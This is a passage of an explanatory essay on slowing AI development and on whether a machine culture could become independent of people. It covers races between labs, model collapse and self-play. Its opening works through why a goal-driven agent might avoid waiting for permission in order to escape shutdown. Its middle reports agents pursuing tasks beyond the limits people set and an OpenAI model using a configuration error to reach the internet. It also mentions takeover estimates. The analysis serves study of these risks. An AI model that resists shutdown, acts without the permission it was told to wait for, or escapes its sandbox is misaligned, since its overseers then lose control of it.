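The strength of this reason depends on how long the wait lasts in ordinary time. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day that people will switch an agent off. If it waits 42 days for permission, its chance of still being on is about 66 per cent, so a goal-driven agent would have a considerable reason not to wait. If it waits one hour, the risk of being switched off is about 0.04 per cent, even though it could have done 42 days of thinking in that hour. The events that threaten its goal happen at their usual pace however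 fast it thinks. A high speed factor therefore means that an owner who wants results misses many more of them during a wait, but it gives the agent little extra reason to avoid waiting unless it has equally fast rivals.

Some goals give a system no reason to hurry. A system with no deadline for proving a theorem loses nothing by starting next week, provided it will still be running then. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued in 2017 that a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible should wait billions of years, because computing takes less energy in a colder universe. (Hanson and two physicists disputed the physics.) But the civilisation in the 2017 paper would secure its resources before waiting, which fits Bostrom's argument fairly well.

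Waiting may also give the system useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows this with a mathematical model of a robot that wants what its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 40 per cent chance of −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2. If it asks first, and the owner knows the answer and stops a bad plan, the expected value is 6. The robot should therefore ask as long as the delay reduces the expected value by less than 4. If it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, asking adds only 0.1, so almost any delay is too long. Such a robot waits only if it has real doubts about the plan and thinks the owner's judgement is sound.

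The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found some tendencies, including one towards choices that leave more options open later, but not towards most of the means on Bostrom's list. The tendency to keep options open could count for or against waiting, because an agent may lose an opportunity while it waits for permission or do something it can't undo if it acts at once.

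These arguments concern what an ideally rational system would do. A current language model does no computing between requests, so if its developer pauses it for a year, it resumes with the next word-piece and has no experience of a long wait that it might want to avoid. Developers can also train agents to stop and ask, by rewarding them for asking and penalising them for going ahead without permission. Many coding agents already ask before they delete files.

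But developers also reward agents for finishing long tasks, and an agent that learns to get past every obstacle may treat a person's refusal as another obstacle. AI agents have sometimes pursued a task beyond the limits people had set, as the agents on the July 2026 message board did. Such cases show that deference can fail in practice, but they don't show that nearly every goal leads to impatience. Much depends on what developers reward, and their customers pay for agents that can work for hours without interrupting anyone.

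### Why a company finds it hard to slow down alone

Developers might want to slow down but not do so because they are competing. Suppose two AI companies can each develop their next model either slowly, with thorough checks, or fast. The table shows the value of each outcome to one company, including profits and the risk of accidents. The other company faces the same choice.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
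|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | 8 | 2 |
| Company goes fast | 10 | 4 |

A company does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 10 rather than 8 if the rival goes slowly, and 4 rather than 2 if the rival goes fast. Both companies reason this way and end up with 4 each, although both could have had 8 by going slowly.

A law could get the companies out of this trap. If a government fined a company 3 for going fast, the values in the bottom row would fall to 7 and 1, and going slowly would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A mutual promise to go slowly would not be enough by itself, since each company would still gain by breaking it.

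The companies may be in an easier position than this. Suppose a reckless lead is so dangerous that going fast alone is worth only 7. Then each company prefers to go slowly as long as the other does, and goes fast only out of fear that the other will. In that case, the companies need good evidence about each other more than they need fines. Some people close to the industry do think the danger is that great. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, said an AI takeover would be something like a coin toss if laboratories built as fast as they could. That is his personal estimate, and executives deciding on next month's training run may not share it.

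Evidence about rivals can also make matters worse. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by skimping on safety. The danger rose with more teams and more hostility between them, but it also rose when teams knew more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks. Knowing how careful a rival is probably helps more than knowing how far it has got.

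### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies described this trap in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatures. It cites "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" on every company and country, and calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, so senior people at rival companies were telling one another and the government that they might want to slow down together.

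The signatories didn't ask for a pause, and they disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes from comments some of them added. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not grow excessive. The statement is therefore good evidence that many insiders wanted the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they would have agreed to use it.

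It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Sam Altman said that the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Development at the frontier seemed to quieten for a few weeks. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared this to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that the comparison was flawed because racing drivers have a rule, while the AI companies had no formal agreement.

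In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that he feared a group of agents like the one in July could take over computers across the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He had thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had then. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

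His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access, the one step a company can take without its rivals. In the two-company example, evaluators who can see whether a company keeps its promises are most useful if both companies would be happy to go slowly together. Government-backed limits are for the harder case, in which a company would cheat.

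The replies were friendly but contained few commitments. Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

The employees and Amodei had both asked the US government for help, but it was less receptive. President Trump said on 26 September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It could help companies trust one another, but it did not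 penalize those that moved fast.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two companies did slow down in the autumn, each on its own. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its defences and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

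On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The company first wanted to improve security and alignment, which is how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no incident had caused the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead loses half of it in a six-week delay.

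These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the competitive trap, in which no company can ever stop. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its pause came at "a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It paused anyway, at least for 11 days. The pauses also show that people at these companies could still decide whether to keep training their most capable models.

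But both pauses were short. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows by about 9 per cent in 11 days and 39 per cent in six weeks. Even if every company had stopped at once, people would have gained little time to catch up.

Anthropic's pause was also partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. But Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January. Moving staff may slow the company's progress for longer than the delay does.

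Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. In October, the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the risk factors of the prospectus for its stock market listing. The post concludes that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it also notes that Anthropic's products kept coming out on schedule, including two new models on 9 November. These releases mean that Anthropic had not yet given up any sales when it announced the delay. They don't show that the delay was a sham, because a delay in pretraining affects the models that customers will get months later.

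### Proposals for a common limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes a law that would include a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. The essay also announced that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security research.

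The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is almost worthless. After the September essay, he compared AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 when they ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the 50 to 85. He supposes that, once AI improves itself, it might need six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Six waiting periods of 14 days would add 84 days. The version Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two Amodei asked for in September. The gap between the two figures fits the two-company example, in which a company can wait much longer if its rivals have to wait too.

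Amodei also hopes that competition can make companies more careful. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a safety practice is possible, attracts good staff because of it, and so pushes others to copy it. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. His objection is a good one if, as he believes, the practices that spread are inadequate for the systems the second race produces.

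Any common limit needs a measure. Pachocki has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text (Kahn, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, 2026). A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next word-piece is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower number means better prediction. OpenAI has begun to publish how its models' perplexity has improved. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it would use perplexity alongside other tests to set thresholds that a company could pass only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

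Perplexity is hard to compare between companies unless they use the same text and the same units, because their models divide text into word-pieces differently. It also doesn't measure much of what developers add after pretraining, such as training to use tools and carry out long tasks. If *Racing to the Precipice* is right, a company that sees from the published figures that it is slightly behind may take more risks to catch up. Publishing the figures would be safer once the thresholds were binding.

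Even a binding American limit would not cover China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this doesn't settle the case against a slowdown, though many opponents think it does. The article estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and obtain American chips. The article compares them to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding behind the leader. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of this advantage and probably slow down as well, though by less. Restrictions on American companies' computing power or research methods would therefore reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

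This is one analyst's estimate of how companies would behave in conditions that have never existed, and a slowdown that lasted for years could use up any lead. Still, the estimate suggests that the United States could impose a moderate limit without first reaching agreement with China. In early December the speed limit was still a proposal. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after its pause, and Anthropic was still due to begin pretraining in January.

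## What escape velocity from human culture would require

Machines that acted without waiting for people could still depend on them for electricity, spare parts or useful knowledge. The claim that machine culture could one day continue without people comes mainly from Moravec, who worked on robots at Carnegie Mellon University and thought human culture was already moving out of human bodies.

### Moravec's genetic takeover

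In *Human Culture*, Moravec (1989) called this change "a genetic takeover underway". He borrowed the term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who thought that the first things to evolve on Earth were clay crystals, which pass on their patterns of flaws as they grow. On this theory, some clays came to use organic molecules, which stored information better, and life eventually carried on without the clay. In *Memetic Takeover*, Tyler credits Moravec with first suggesting that human culture would cause a modern takeover, with genes in the position of the clay.

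In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued roughly as follows:

1. The ancestors of human beings inherited almost everything they needed through their genes.
2. People also inherit culture, which they store outside their genes in brains, libraries and computers.
3. Culture still depends completely on people, but machines do more each year to maintain it and add to it.
4. Sooner or later, machines will know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
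5. Culture can then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human genes are no longer needed to carry it.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Machines can take over more and more of a job without ever taking over all of it. An airliner's autopilot does most of the flying, but airlines still employ pilots. Moravec expected machines to take over the rest too because computing power was growing. *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos* (Yaeger, 1987) summarises a talk in which Moravec predicted human-level intelligence in 20 to 50 years, depending on whether it had to run on a supercomputer or a desktop machine.

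Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, added a timetable of four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade. The first, due between 2000 and 2010, would do jobs such as weeding lawns and tuning up cars. The second would learn from praise and punishment, and the third would practise in simulations. The fourth, due by 2040, would reason as well as people and could carry out an order as general as "make more robots". Robot bodies have developed more slowly than he predicted, since the robot that households bought in the 2000s was a vacuum cleaner. Reasoning has developed faster, since by November 2026 Claude could help a mathematician find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that passed independent computer checks. Moravec knew that reasoning was easier for computers than seeing and grasping, but he expected the two to come together in robots that could look after themselves.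 So far machines have become much better at adding to culture than at maintaining the equipment that culture depends on.

### Two meanings of escape velocity

Moravec titled the first chapter of *Robot* (1998) "Escape Velocity". The blog post *Machines break down?* (2009) reproduces his explanation of the title. People believed that whatever goes up must come down until Newton showed that a fast enough projectile never returns. Moravec wrote that everybody in an industrial society similarly knows that machines break down, but that this will stop being true as machines increasingly design and repair themselves. Once machines reach escape velocity, he wrote, they will become more capable "without further help from us".

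The same chapter describes another way culture outpaces people. Moravec (1998), in *Community life and chipped silicon*, contrasts an African village with Manhattan and a stone axe with a microprocessor. He writes that people evolved for something like the village, but the modern world arose "much too fast for our biology to have kept up".

Culture can change faster than human biology without becoming independent of people. People evolved a taste for sugar when sweet food was rare, and the taste now harms many of them because culture has made sugar cheap. Changes like this have been happening at least since the invention of farming, without intelligent machines. But if everyone in Manhattan vanished tomorrow, the city's culture would stop developing, however fast it had been changing. Evidence that culture changes too fast for human bodies or instincts to adapt is therefore not evidence that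 it could continue without people.

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec treats machine independence as a remedy for human strain. He complains that schooling can take up half a working lifetime and that some people never adjust. He argues that further progress "can decouple us from the change", because once machines do the work, people can go back to something like village life. He expects "tame" machines to support people in this retirement for a while, but thinks the future belongs to "wild" ones beyond human constraints.

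In Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, "our culture" becomes free of human biology, and machines are heirs who carry on what people began. The nickname "escape velocity from human culture" suggests instead that machines leave human culture behind too. Both versions are possible, since a machine culture could become independent while still consisting mostly of human material, just as someone who leaves home may still cook their mother's recipes.

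### Whether genes keep culture on a leash

Some evolutionary theorists deny that culture can ever become fully independent of genes. In 1981 the biologists Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson wrote that natural selection keeps culture "on a leash". In a more recent version of the argument, if a custom harms the people who follow it, those who are more careful about what they copy will have more surviving children. If this carefulness is partly genetic, it will become more common, and later generations will be less likely to pick up harmful customs.

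Tim Tyler rejects this argument on the blog that carries his post *Holocene extinction and memetic takeover* (2015). He replies that resistance can come too late even if selection favours it. Selection favoured dodos that avoided being killed, but dodos still went extinct. He also points out that a parasite that can live in several species is more likely to wipe out a host, because it can survive that host's extinction. Similarly, culture would survive human extinction if machines could also carry it.

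The reply is right about the genetic leash, which works by changing the minds that culture passes through and so cannot constrain information that passes only between machines. The leash also takes many human generations to work. But people can control machines much faster by choosing which ones to build, buy and run, and escaping the genetic leash would not end that control.

### Where the comparison with rockets fails

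A physicist can calculate the escape velocity of the Earth from its mass M, its radius r and the gravitational constant G:

v = √(2GM/r)

Escape velocity at Earth's surface is about 11.2 kilometres per second. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile launched at this speed needs no further push. Gravity slows it as it rises, but weakens with distance and never brings it back.

A rocket needs escape velocity only because its engines stop. With enough fuel, it could leave the Earth at walking pace. A machine culture would always need electricity and replacement hardware, even if nobody was improving its computers. If it could supply these itself, it could be independent however slowly it developed. Otherwise, even a culture that developed very fast could stop within minutes of a power cut.

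A culture can also regress long after it seemed secure, whereas a spacecraft that has escaped does not return unless something else acts on it. For example, people have forgotten how to make things that their ancestors made routinely.

In the same passage, Moravec also compared machines to wood that someone rubs until it catches fire, which is a better comparison. Rubbed wood cools down again unless it gets hot enough to burn, after which the fire's own heat keeps it going. But the fire still needs fuel and air, it goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it, and people can put it out. The comparison draws attention to whether the machines replace what they use up.

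### What a machine culture would have to supply

Brinkmann and colleagues distinguish three processes in cultural evolution: variation, transmission and selection. To be independent, a machine culture would have to produce new ideas, pass them on and keep the better ones without further human contribution. To survive, it would also need energy, chips and repairs.

| Requirement | What machines can do | What people still supply |
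|---|---|---|
| Variation | Produce new texts, designs, proofs and strategies | Most of the material that models first learn from, and many of the problems |
| Transmission | Copy files exactly and teach other models | Decisions about which models to train, and on what |
| Selection | Check proofs, test code and rank content | Goals, ratings and purchases |
| Energy | Forecast demand and control equipment | Power stations, grids and fuel |
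| Chips | Help to design them | Factories, materials and most of the skilled work |
| Repair | Detect faults and move work to other computers | Replacement of broken parts |

Computer viruses show why all the requirements matter, because they can spread without human consent and still be far from independent. Tyler observes that viruses copy themselves without going through a human brain. Antivirus software removes some and misses others, which is a kind of selection. But for most of the history of computing, human programmers wrote the new viruses, and every virus ran on computers that people had built.

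Copying can generate some variation by itself. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment by Winfield and Blackmore in which robots imitated one another's movements. They made mistakes, which later robots copied, and different patterns of movement became established as something like traditions. But the patterns did not obviously improve, and cumulative culture requires improvement.

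*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) combined all three processes in one experiment with language models. Each agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice that amount, so everyone did better if everyone gave. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, while groups that used GPT-4o did not. Agents can therefore pass on and improve a custom, at least with some models. But the researchers set the rules, including which agents survived, so people still controlled selection.

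People control much of the selection outside laboratories too. Developers ask people which of two answers is better and train models to give more answers like the preferred one. Brinkmann and colleagues compare this to a teacher choosing among a student's solutions. Customers then choose among the models. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that human preferences shape how machine behaviour evolves.

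People also do the selecting in Moravec's own 1994 forecast. Fully automated companies do their own research, build better robots and compete for human customers, and only companies that offer something people want can pay their taxes and survive. People invent nothing and repair nothing, but their choices still determine which machines do well, so this economy would pass most of the test but fail on selection.

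*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people have never before faced a culture that could spread without them. Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to write, read and copy it, so cultures that harmed their members too badly were at a disadvantage. This protection could weaken if AI systems come to communicate more with one another and take part in culture almost independently. The paper forecasts a gradual change, as people's part in the process shrinks.

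One objection is that it makes no sense to ask whether machines could have an independent culture, because AI systems, like libraries, are a technology for passing on human culture. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, prefer to treat AI systems as a social and cultural technology instead of as humanlike minds. But they also expect this technology to have dynamics of its own and to change the culture it describes. Unlike a library, an AI system can write new texts and then learn from them. Whether it could continue to do so without people does not depend on whether it counts as a mind.

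### How many learners a culture needs

A culture that passes on its skills imperfectly has to make up for the losses. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, later one of Brinkmann's co-authors, published a model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled member of the group. Most fall short, but a few happen to do better than their teacher. The change in the group's average skill from one generation to the next is

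change in skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α is how far the most common attempt falls short of the teacher, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. β measures how much the attempts vary. The natural logarithm of the group's size, ln N, appears because a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional learner, although each additional person adds less. The constant ε, about 0.577, accounts for a few very good attempts pulling the average above the most common result.

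The group keeps the skill if the change is zero or more. Setting it to zero gives the smallest group that can do so:

N = e^(α/β − ε)

If α/β = 7, the answer is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. The table gives the change per generation in units of β:

| Learners | Change in average skill |
|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 |
| 616 | 0 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 |
| 10,000 | +2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | +7.4 |

The threshold rises steeply with difficulty. If α/β is 8 instead of 7, the group needs about 1,670 learners.

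Henrich used the model to explain why the Aboriginal people of Tasmania had a simpler set of tools than people on the Australian mainland. Rising seas cut Tasmania off more than 10,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that its inhabitants later stopped making bone tools. Henrich argued that there were too few of them, about 4,000 when Europeans arrived, to preserve the most difficult skills.

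Other researchers dispute this. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they lived, so giving some up need not have been a loss. Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the evidence does not support population size as a general explanation for the complexity of a people's technology. They also criticised the assumption that learners copy the best person in the whole group, since people often learn from their parents. Henrich and others replied that the critics had misunderstood the models. In an experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013), groups of 2 to 16 people learned to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and larger groups were better at keeping and improving the designs. This supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it explains what happened in Tasmania.

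The formula can be applied to machines only as an illustration. A company can run a million copies of a model, far more than the threshold, but near-identical copies count for less because they tend to make the same attempts. Suppose 1,000 agents fall into 100 groups of ten, and the agents in each group always make the same attempt. With only 100 different attempts, skill falls by 1.8 per generation, whereas it would rise by 0.5 if all 1,000 attempts were different.

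Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, found a case of such uniformity. They gave psychological tests to GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5, with 100 runs for each combination of model and language. On some questions about emotion, the answers did not vary and were all extremely positive. The researchers attribute this to the training that makes models sound helpful. This result comes from two older models answering questions about feelings, so models may vary much more when they look for a proof or write a program. Developers can also give copies different instructions or different material to learn from.

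People also duplicate each other's work to some extent, and two scientists who make the same discovery add only one discovery to their culture. Guilbeault and colleagues review evidence that researchers who work with similar ideas often make the same discovery at nearly the same time, and that it is partly predictable which pairs of researchers will do so.

Machines can copy a file without mistakes, an advantage that the model leaves out. For a stored program, both α and β are zero, so the skill neither declines nor improves, however many copies are made. Exact copying removes the problem that Henrich thought had caused the Tasmanians to lose skills. But a culture that only copied exactly would never develop. It would need another source of variation and a way to recognise which variations were improvements. Henrich's learners can always tell who is best, but machines can do this easily only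 in some fields.

### AlphaGo Zero

Go is one of those fields, because the rules determine who has won. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had begun by learning from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. As Silver and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), it started with random moves and learned from games against itself:

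1. A neural network looked at a position, suggested moves and estimated which side would win.
2. The program used these suggestions to search ahead, which usually led it to a better move than the network had suggested.
3. It played the game to the end in this way.
4. It adjusted the network so that its suggestions came closer to the moves chosen by the search, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

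The improved network then made the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee 100 games to 0. A person playing two-hour games nonstop would need more than 1,100 years to play 4.9 million.

In three days, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered strategies that people had developed over many centuries and found others that people had missed. This is good evidence that machines can produce variation without human examples, and that they don't always need to start from human knowledge. But people had supplied the rules, the goal of winning, the learning method and the computers. AlphaGo Zero could not have abandoned Go and invented a better game.

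It is also doubtful that AlphaGo Zero had a culture, since culture has to come from others and the program had only its own earlier versions to learn from. Brinkmann and colleagues describe its training as individual learning on a scale no person could match. The clearest cultural effect was on people. According to an analysis they cite, the quality of professional players' decisions hardly improved from 1950 to 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo's victory. Players copied the program but also began to make moves unlike both its moves and those of earlier players. So although the machine learned independently, it did not leave human culture behind, because its discoveries became part of a human tradition.

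Self-play can also leave weaknesses unnoticed because both players share them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a much stronger Go program that had learned mostly from millions of games against itself. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to defend. The program was poor at ordinary Go, and people could learn the trick and use it without a computer. The opponent that exposes such a weakness could be another machine, however, so this is an argument for varied opponents, not necessarily human ones.

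### Self-play for language models

A language model that sets its own problems needs a way to check its answers, because language has no final score as a game does. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one model both set and solve coding problems, such as predicting what a short program would print, and a computer checked the answers by running the programs. The model received no reward for setting a problem that it always or never solved. Otherwise, the reward was the share of attempts that failed, so harder problems earned more. A problem solved in two out of eight attempts, for example, earned 0.75.

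The researchers gave the model no human-written problems for this training. A version with 7 billion weights practised only on code, yet its average score across coding and mathematics tests rose by about 10 percentage points, with most of the gain in mathematics. The gain increased with model size, from about 6 points for a model with 3 billion weights to 13 for one with 14 billion.

"Zero" means something different in Absolute Zero than in AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, but Absolute Zero began with a model already trained on a huge amount of human text and code. A model that knew nothing would have had little to learn from, because random word-pieces would almost never form a valid program. The experiment shows that a model can improve further without new human examples after it has absorbed a large part of human culture. That could be enough to meet the definition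 of escape velocity, which excludes only further human contributions.

Whether the progress continues matters more. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang and colleagues had one copy of a model set questions and another answer them. The second copy tried each question several times, and its most common answer counted as correct, without any check by a computer. This method can't correct a mistake that the model makes in most of its attempts. A 4-billion-weight model gained about 6.5 points in mathematics, but as the questions became harder, the share of the answers it learned from that were correct fell from about 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third.

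Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that unguided self-improvement often levels off quickly or reverses, as the questions become less varied and drift away from anything useful. A small continuing human contribution still helped. When they added a small set of human examples, an 8-billion-weight model scored about 3 points higher in mathematics than it did with R-Zero.

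*Dr. Zero* (2026), by Zhenrui Yue and colleagues, applies self-play to agents that answer questions with a search engine. One copy of a model writes questions and another searches for the answers. The agents matched or beat others trained on human-written questions and answers. The search engine gives them information that was not already in the model, which may help prevent the drift. But people wrote the text it searches, so the agents still depend on human writing.

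On this evidence, self-play improves models, but the gains tend to level off when the model has to judge its own work and may last longer when something outside the model can correct it. All of these experiments used fairly small models, and the largest ones may do better. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude shows how far a strong model can go when a computer can check every step. But the model worked with a mathematician on a problem that people had posed, and built on centuries of human mathematics.

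### Model collapse and the value of old data

A machine culture could also decline if each model learned from the one before. Suppose a rare word makes up 1 per cent of a language. A model writes a sample of 100 words, and the next model learns only from that sample. The sample has a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of missing the word, in which case no later model can learn it. A larger sample is less likely to miss this word, but some words will be rarer still. Over many generations, common elements of the culture replace rare ones.

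In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the output of the one before. The output deteriorated over the generations. Given the beginning of a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The deterioration was much smaller when each generation was also trained on a tenth of the original data.

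Replacing all the old data is an unusual way to run a culture, rather like burning the library after each generation has written its own books. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared it with adding each generation's output to everything that came before. In a simple mathematical model, let E be the error after one generation. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is

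n × E

and therefore grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

which never exceeds 1.65 × E, however many generations follow. After 100 generations, replacement has made the error 100 times as large, while accumulation has made it at most 65 per cent larger. Experiments with small models of language, images and molecules agreed with the theory.

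This removes one argument that machines will always need people. A machine culture could avoid collapse by keeping the human writing it already has, without people writing anything more. That does not show that machines would add anything good to it, though. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues found conditions in which even one machine-made example in a thousand can eventually stop a model from improving as its training data grow. The two results are compatible because an error that stays below a limit may also stop falling, so a machine culture could survive without making progress.

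*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that a model can learn from generated data without collapsing if a checker removes enough of the bad examples, even if the checker makes mistakes. But *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi et al., 2025) showed that in a simple model the gains last only for a time. With repeated training, the learner comes to agree with the checker, including where the checker is wrong. A machine culture that judged novels by a fixed standard would therefore eventually produce novels that met the standard and then stop improving. To go further, it would have to improve the standard as well, perhaps by testing its ideas against the physical world.

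### Energy, chips and repair

The equipment that runs a machine culture fails often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. Software usually restarted the work automatically, and Meta reported only three interruptions that needed significant manual intervention. But moving work to a spare computer doesn't repair the broken one, and without new parts the spares eventually run out.

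New parts are much harder to make than to install. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. One Dutch company, ASML, builds these machines from about 100,000 parts, with the help of thousands of suppliers. An independent machine culture would need to replace this network or find a simpler way to make good enough chips. It would also need to run mines, power stations and transport, and repair the robots that did the work.

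The threshold can be put in a simple formula. Let b be the share of their number that the machines can build each year without human help, and d the share that wears out. Without help from people, the number of working machines after t years is

N × (1 + b − d)^t

where N is the number at the start. If 10 per cent wear out each year and the machines can build no replacements, half are gone after about six and a half years. If they can replace 8 per cent a year, they last much longer, but their number still halves in about 34 years. If they can replace 12 per cent, it grows. These numbers are invented, but they show that independence depends on whether b is at least as large as d. Faster thinking helps only if it leads to better ways of making and repairing things.

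A culture might become independent of human ideas long before it could pass this threshold. A medieval monastery could copy manuscripts, train novices and settle its own disputes without the ideas of nearby villagers, but it still needed the grain they grew. Machines could be in the same position if they did all the research and paid people to run the power stations. Their culture would not have reached escape velocity because it would still depend on human work, even if the workers didn't know what the electricity was used for.

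## Whether people could keep up, and what would be lost if they could not

People might still be able to follow, learn from and influence a machine culture that could survive without them. Neil Levy thinks they probably could. In a 2016 paper, he answers the fear that very intelligent machines would destroy humanity, and the fear that they would keep people as "pampered pets" whose science and novels no longer mattered to anyone but humans.

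### Levy's case for a partnership

Levy reasons roughly as follows:

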